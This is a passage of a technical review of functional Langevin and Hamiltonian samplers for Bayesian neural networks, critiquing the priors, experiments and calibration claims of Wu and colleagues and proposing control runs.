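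$V$ has no formula for a real network, and Wang and colleagues' simulation showed that estimating it takes a lot of computation even at a few inputs. For a wide network, a Gaussian with the kernel $K_N$ of the infinite-width limit could replace $V$, which would require solving one more linear system per step. However, $V$ has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so with this replacement the density can have infinite total mass unless the chosen functional prior is narrower than the limiting Gaussian in every direction.

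A simpler option is to keep the weight prior and add the functional prior to it without dividing. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) do this in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, using a Gaussian weight prior and a penalty $\tfrac{\tau}{2} f^\top K^{-1} f$ for each output at a set of context points, which serve as measurement points. They take $K$ from the last hidden layer of a network with fixed weights. They interpret the penalty as the likelihood of artificial observations, all equal to zero, at the context points, and use the resulting posterior as the prior for the real data.

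This is a consistent Bayesian model, and an ordinary weight sampler can draw from its posterior. The sampled functions have density proportional to $p(D \mid f)\,V(f)\,p_0(f)$, so both priors affect the result. If each prior gives an output a standard normal distribution, their normalised product has variance $1/2$, and the modeller no longer gets the uncertainty specified by a carefully chosen kernel. The extra computation is small. For fSGLD, the corresponding change is to restore the weight-decay term. The weights then have a stationary distribution, but it does not give the function posterior that Wu and colleagues want.

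Another approach puts all the approximation into the prior. Wu and colleagues cite Tran and colleagues (2022), who adjust a weight prior before training to minimize the Wasserstein distance between the distribution over functions it induces and a Gaussian process. Sampling then needs no determinant or measurement points. Fitting the prior takes extra computation, and the family of weight priors limits how closely it can match the Gaussian process.

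The model $f = e^w$ with target Gamma(2, 1) allows a direct comparison. The fitted prior on $w$ is Gaussian, with the same mean and variance that $\log f$ has under the target.

| Density over the weight | Mean of $f$ | Probability that $f > 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 0.092 |
| fSGLD | 1 | 0.018 |
| fSGLD with the determinant, or with division by the implied prior | 2 | 0.092 |
| fSGLD with a standard normal weight prior added | 1.12 | 0.008 |
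| Fitted Gaussian weight prior | 2.11 | 0.115 |

The fitted prior is only an approximation, but it comes much closer to the target than fSGLD without a determinant. Adding a weight prior guarantees a proper distribution, but in this example it does not bring the upper tail any closer to the target.

None of the repairs to fSGLD removes the dependence on measurement points, but a different formula for the prior energy can. Mercer's theorem writes a kernel as a sum $k(x, x') = \sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(x) \phi_i(x')$ over fixed functions $\phi_i$ that are orthogonal to one another. If $c_i$ is the coefficient of $\phi_i$ in the network's function, the prior energy of the first $R$ terms is

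$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{R} \frac{c_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Extra inputs now only make the coefficient estimates more accurate, and $R$ explicitly sets the strength of the prior. Noise in the estimates still matters, because squaring a noisy coefficient adds its variance to the energy. For photographs, the functions $\phi_i$ have no simple formula and must be approximated separately. The energy still depends only on $f$, so sampling weights from it without a determinant or a weight prior still has the problems of the volume factor and the infinite integral.

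## Experiments on functional samplers and calibration

Functional SGLD and SGHMC do not sample exactly from the function posterior, but they could still predict well. Wu and colleagues claim that these samplers give better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than weight-space samplers and functional variational methods. Their evidence comes from a one-dimensional curve, seven small regression datasets, image classification and a sequential decision task.

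### A curve with gaps in the data

The curve is the sum of three waves: a sine of height 1 with 1.5 cycles per unit of $x$, a sine of height 0.5 with 3.5 cycles, and a cosine of height 0.3 with 4.5 cycles. The noise has standard deviation 0.5. Ten training inputs lie between −0.75 and −0.25 and ten between 0.25 and 0.75, so the middle and both ends have no data. The fastest wave completes more than two cycles inside the middle gap. The data cannot determine the curve there, so a good method should give a wide interval.

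Wu and colleagues ran each sampler on a tanh network with two hidden layers of 100 units, discarded the first 2,000 iterations and kept 80 samples from the next 8,000. They judged the results from plots. fSGLD and fSGHMC followed the curve near the data and gave reasonable intervals elsewhere. SGLD was too confident at the left end, and SGHMC widened its interval between −0.4 and −0.25, even though there was data there.

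This experiment uses one dataset and reports no numerical score. With a Gaussian process prior and Gaussian noise, the exact function posterior can be computed by solving one linear system with 20 unknowns. Comparing the 80 samples with that posterior would have been a stricter test of the central claim about which distribution the samplers draw from.

### Seven regression datasets

The regression datasets come from UCI, a public repository, and range in size from 308 yachts to about 46,000 protein measurements. Wu and colleagues split each dataset ten times into 90% training and 10% test data. The networks had two hidden layers of ten units. Each sampler discarded the first 500 iterations and kept 15 samples from the next 1,500. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), followed by the reported NLL; lower is better for both. The last column shows the hybrid of sampling and variational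 inference from Wu and colleagues' 2025 paper.

| Dataset | SGLD | SGHMC | fSGLD | fSGHMC | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 1.09 / −0.37 | 1.19 / −2.06 | 0.41 / −2.46 | 0.25 / −3.37 | 0.37 / −5.03 |
| Boston | 1.23 / −0.60 | 1.31 / −2.25 | 0.36 / −2.20 | 0.24 / −3.26 | 0.36 / −3.74 |
| Concrete | 1.10 / −0.54 | 1.15 / −2.51 | 0.45 / −1.63 | 0.28 / −2.74 | 0.40 / −5.00 |
| Energy | 1.04 / −0.58 | 1.07 / −2.39 | 0.24 / −2.25 | 0.18 / −4.29 | 0.23 / −5.70 |
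| Wine | 1.08 / −0.90 | 1.14 / −2.50 | 0.71 / −2.53 | 0.62 / −2.34 | 0.68 / −3.77 |
| Kin8nm | 1.20 / −0.60 | 1.26 / −2.29 | 0.74 / −2.24 | 0.37 / −2.00 | 0.57 / −0.31 |
| Protein | 1.12 / −0.60 | 1.21 / −2.20 | 0.84 / −2.10 | 0.83 / −2.02 | 0.95 / −2.07 |

fSGHMC had the lowest error on every dataset, and fSGLD beat both weight-space samplers on every dataset. The NLL results are less uniform. SGHMC had a better NLL than fSGLD on five of the seven datasets and a better one than fSGHMC on wine, Kin8nm (a simulated robot arm) and protein. On Kin8nm the functional variational method FBNN did best, at −2.45.

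The baselines' errors are a bigger problem. They are close to 1 on datasets with very different units, so Wu and colleagues almost certainly rescaled the targets to variance 1. Always predicting the average label would then give an RMSE of about 1. SGLD, SGHMC, FBNN and IFBNN all did worse than that on all seven datasets, so the functional samplers beat methods that had learned almost nothing useful.

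The chains were also short, covering at most 2 units of simulated time in 2,000 iterations with a step size of at most 0.001. Under SGLD with a standard normal prior, a weight that the data do not inform has a correlation of 0.61 with its starting value after the 500 discarded iterations. Successive samples of that weight have a correlation of 0.90, so the 15 samples are equivalent to one or two independent ones.

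The NLL values do not fit the errors. For Gaussian predictions with the same spread at every test input, the best possible average is

$$\mathrm{NLL} \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(2\pi e\,\mathrm{RMSE}^2\right) = 1.42 + \log \mathrm{RMSE}.$$

For fSGHMC on the yacht data, this bound is 0.03, but the reported value is −3.37. For SGHMC, the bound is 1.59 and the reported value is −2.06. A model whose spread varies with the input can go below the bound, but one that predicts worse than a constant would have to be almost exact on most inputs and very wrong on a few to do so. The two measures therefore probably use different scales.

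On Kin8nm, fSGHMC has less than a third of SGHMC's error, but its NLL is worse by 0.29. If the same offset applies to all methods, this implies that fSGHMC is poorly calibrated. Assuming a constant spread, its predicted standard deviation must be at least 2.4 times too small or more than seven times too large.

### Images and unfamiliar inputs

For the image experiments, Wu and colleagues used ResNet-18 and ten samples per method. On CIFAR-10 they discarded 80 iterations and drew the samples from the next 20. The functional prior was a Gaussian process designed for classification. They used the entropy of the averaged prediction to detect unfamiliar inputs. These were clothing images for the digit classifier, digits for the clothing classifier, and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

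| Method | MNIST error | AUROC | Fashion-MNIST error | AUROC | CIFAR-10 error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 2.73% | 0.859 | 13.92% | 0.633 | 49.56% | 0.669 |
| SGHMC | 2.97% | 0.853 | 13.72% | 0.589 | 48.13% | 0.639 |
| fSGLD | 1.89% | 0.960 | 11.66% | 0.849 | 33.57% | 0.672 |
| fSGHMC | 1.64% | 0.931 | 11.91% | 0.880 | 31.99% | 0.717 |
| FBNN | 3.99% | 0.801 | 14.36% | 0.814 | 53.71% | 0.612 |
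| IFBNN | 3.64% | 0.949 | 14.15% | 0.838 | 53.38% | 0.616 |

The functional samplers had the lowest error on all three datasets. They also detected unfamiliar images much better on the two simpler datasets, though IFBNN beat fSGHMC on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, fSGLD's error was 16 points lower than SGLD's, but its AUROC was only 0.003 higher. The measurement points were training images, so the prior never acted directly on unfamiliar ones. The better detection probably came from a better-fitted classifier.

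All six methods fitted CIFAR-10 poorly. In Sommer and colleagues' 2026 comparison, ordinary SGHMC on a ResNet-18 had an error of 9.0% with eight chains and 11.4% with the best single chain. The weight-space baselines here made about five times as many errors, and the functional samplers more than three times as many. With errors this high, the experiment cannot show whether a functional prior helps a well-fitted image classifier.

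The printed settings also leave it unclear which distribution the chains sampled. The initial step size is 0.01. Because the printed update multiplies the likelihood gradient by $N/n$, this is equivalent to ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 500, when 0.1 is typical. The code almost certainly scales the gradient differently, but without knowing how it scales the noise, readers cannot tell at what temperature the chains ran.

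### The mushroom bandit

A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which an agent sees a description, chooses an action and learns the reward of that action only. Here the agent sees 22 features of a mushroom and eats or rejects it. It earns 5 points for eating an edible mushroom and nothing for rejecting any mushroom. If it eats a poisonous one, it loses 35 points with a probability of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the version of the task. Regret is the difference between the reward of an oracle that always makes the right choice and the agent's reward.

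For each mushroom, the agent uses Thompson sampling, which draws one network from the posterior and takes the action with the higher predicted reward. Uncertainty matters because an agent that is confidently wrong about some kind of mushroom rejects it and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the posterior is spread out, the agent occasionally draws a network that predicts a higher reward for eating that kind, and so tries one.

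Wu and colleagues ran 10,000 iterations and found that fSGLD had the lowest cumulative regret in all three versions. They compared it with SGLD, FBNN, IFBNN and a variational method with a weight prior, but not with fSGHMC. However, fitting the data faster also lowers regret, whatever the quality of a method's uncertainty. The functional agent may also have had a head start, because they fitted its prior to 1,000 randomly chosen training points. If those points included rewards, the agent began with information that the weight-space agents had to gain by eating mushrooms.

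### Changing the samples, the measurement points and the prior

Drawing ten times as many samples made almost no difference on the yacht and Boston data. With 150 samples, fSGHMC's errors were 0.25 on yacht and 0.27 on Boston, and SGLD's were 1.10 and 1.25. On the curve, 10, 80 and 200 samples gave nearly the same results. The number of samples therefore did not limit accuracy, but the test does not show that the chains had converged, because a chain that stays in one region would give the same result.

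Wu and colleagues tried 10, 40 and 400 measurement points on the curve, and the number had little effect. On the regression data, using 40 points instead of every training input raised fSGHMC's error from 0.25 to 0.30 and its NLL from −3.37 to −2.74 on yacht. On Boston, the error rose from 0.24 to 0.29 and the NLL from −3.26 to −2.61. Wu and colleagues suggest that using more points gives a more accurate estimate of the prior gradient. But more points also strengthen the prior, which had already been fitted to the same training data.

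On the curve, a linear kernel gave a poor fit, flattened the prediction in the middle gap and produced intervals at the ends that missed the true function, so the sampler does respond to the prior. Fitting the prior for 10, 20 or 100 passes gave clearly different priors but almost the same final predictions. Wu and colleagues interpret this as robustness. But the gaps contain no data to override the prior, so different priors should give different intervals there. If they do not, the network's architecture and starting weights probably determine much of the uncertainty.

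Wu and colleagues also ran the samplers with an unfitted prior that had a mean of zero and, as printed, the kernel $k(x, x') = 1$. With that kernel, the prior and therefore the posterior would contain only constant functions. The samplers still fitted the curve, so either the 1 is only the scale of an ordinary kernel or the samples do not follow the stated posterior. On the yacht data the error was 0.58 for fSGLD and 0.51 for fSGHMC, so both kept about three quarters of their gain over SGLD and SGHMC.

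### The hybrid of variational inference and sampling

Wu and colleagues' 2025 method, functional variational inference MCMC (FVIMC), alternates a variational stage, which fits a Gaussian over weights, with a sampling stage, which runs fSGLD. After each fSGLD run, a transformation stage learns an invertible map from functions drawn from the Gaussian to the sampled ones. It tries a linear map and one or two nonlinear ones, and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. The variational stage penalises both the Wasserstein distance between the network's distribution over functions and the prior, and the difference between their variances.

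The next variational stage works on the transformed functions, so the final distribution is a Gaussian over weights passed through all the maps. On the curve, the method used 11 variational stages and 10 sampling stages.

To justify alternating the stages, Wu and colleagues argue that functional variational inference and fSGLD move a distribution along the same path if they start from the same point. The argument uses the same functional Langevin equation as fSGLD and the same proof of its stationary distribution, so it also omits the volume factor. In the earlier example with $f = e^w$ and a Gamma(2, 1) target, an exact variational stage would target a mean of 2, while the sampling stage converges to a mean of 1. The argument also applies to variational inference with the KL divergence, but the method uses a Wasserstein distance, and Wu and colleagues show that the two are equivalent only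 in special cases.

In the 2025 paper, the hybrid had the lowest error of the eight methods on six of the seven regression datasets, tying with fSGLD on Boston, and the best NLL on five. On Kin8nm, its NLL of −0.31 was worse than SGLD's. The paper does not compare the hybrid with fSGHMC, but fSGHMC's errors in the other paper are lower than the hybrid's on all seven datasets. The results should be comparable because the SGLD and fSGLD figures are identical in the two papers.

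Adding the sampling stage to the variational one lowered the error only a little, from 0.45 to 0.37 on yacht, from 0.44 to 0.40 on concrete and from 0.61 to 0.57 on Kin8nm. Replacing the Wasserstein distance with the KL divergence had a much larger effect, raising the hybrid's error on yacht from 0.37 to 0.92.

The paper's image experiments use a small network with two hidden layers of 50 units and do not include CIFAR-10. The hybrid's test error was 4.95% on MNIST and 14.57% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 5.21% and 15.99% for fSGLD. It detected unfamiliar images better than fSGLD on MNIST (0.832 against 0.756) but slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST (0.800 against 0.810).

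### What the results say about calibration

Neither paper reports a calibration error, and the measures they report (RMSE, classification error, AUROC and NLL) cannot isolate calibration. The only direct evidence is a plot in the 2025 paper, for the one-dimensional curve, of how often the observed values fall below each predicted quantile. For a calibrated method, 10% of them fall below the 10% quantile. Wu and colleagues describe the hybrid's calibration on this curve as competitive, without giving a number. Neither paper compares the samplers with a temperature-scaled network or a deep ensemble.

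Fitting the prior to the training data could damage calibration. The harm is usually small if the fit only sets a length scale and a variance. But the 2025 paper's plots label the fitted prior a "GP posterior", and Wu and colleagues comment on how its variance changes between regions with and without data. Their comment concerns a Matérn kernel, which gives a Gaussian process the same variance everywhere until the modeller conditions it on observations.

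If the samplers used such a conditioned process as their prior, they counted every label twice. With plenty of data, this makes the standard deviation too small by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and a nominal 95% interval covers the truth only about 83% of the time. The plots may only illustrate the kernel, in which case no label was counted twice. Measuring coverage on the test data would show whether the samplers have this problem.

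### Why the functional samplers did better

Sampling over functions is the least likely explanation. The fSGLD update is the SGLD update with a different prior term, so it injects the same noise into the same weights. Wang and colleagues' result also implies that, for linear models, ordinary weight-space Langevin dynamics already samples in function space.

Faster fitting probably accounts for much of the gain. A baseline that predicts worse than a constant has hardly used its data, yet results from Hron and colleagues and from Kobialka and colleagues show that weight-space samplers with Gaussian priors can fit regression data well. The functional samplers may have reached a reasonable fit within 2,000 iterations because they had no weight prior pulling them away from the data, or because the fitted prior also pulled them towards it. The yacht results without a fitted prior favour the first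 explanation.

Each iteration of fSGLD also takes more computation than one of SGLD. On the protein data, Wu and colleagues report that 2,000 iterations took 240 seconds with fSGLD and 6.5 seconds with SGLD, so SGLD could have run about 37 times as many iterations in the same time.

Part of the gain may come from a better prior, since smoothness is a sensible assumption for most of these datasets. Testing this requires giving an ordinary weight-space sampler the same prior. *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (2025) constructs a density over weights under which the network's functions approximately follow a chosen Gaussian process, and samples it with standard Monte Carlo methods. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2024) matches a chosen functional prior by learning the activation functions of a wide network with one hidden layer. Hron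 and colleagues' sampler works well for this kind of network.

A useful experiment would start every sampler from the same trained networks, tune each step size, and continue until parallel chains agree on the predictions. It would choose the kernel on data that it does not use again, give every method the same computing time, and report interval coverage and ECE as well as NLL. Each of the following runs would test one explanation:

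| Run | What it would mean if it matched fSGLD |
|---|---|
| SGLD with a Gaussian weight prior | The original gain came from faster fitting |
| SGLD with a weight prior matched to the Gaussian process | The gain came from the prior, and a functional sampler is unnecessary |
| fSGLD with an unfitted kernel | Fitting the prior to the data contributed little |
| The exact Gaussian process posterior | The neural network added nothing |

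The last run needs no sampling and takes a fraction of a second on the 277 yacht training examples. If fSGLD still did better than the matched weight prior after long runs, the remaining possible explanations would be the volume factor, the choice of measurement points and errors in the matching.

### Work by other groups

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of fSGLD or fSGHMC. Recent studies of functional priors have mostly used variational inference. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) points out that flexible functional priors, such as those defined by a simulator or another neural network, rarely have a computable density. fSGLD needs the gradient of the prior's density, which limits it to priors like the Gaussian process.

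In *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction*, Lee, Koo and Kim (2026) forecast ship positions in New York harbour ten minutes ahead, using a network that predicts how a ship's state changes over time. They keep the Gaussian weight prior and add a Gaussian process penalty on the network's outputs at fixed measurement points, then fit a Gaussian over weights to only 5 to 10 observations per ship. They set the kernel and the measurement points using other ships, so the prior does not reuse the test ship's data.

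Over 40 test trajectories, the functional prior with points near turns and slowdowns reduced the average position error from 3.03 to 2.66 km. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the predicted distribution with the observed position and depends on both accuracy and calibration, fell from 1.51 to 1.41 km. The weight prior alone had a slightly better NLL, 18.90 against 18.96. Lee and colleagues conclude that calibration improved, but better accuracy alone could explain the lower CRPS, which fell by 7% while the position error fell by 12%.
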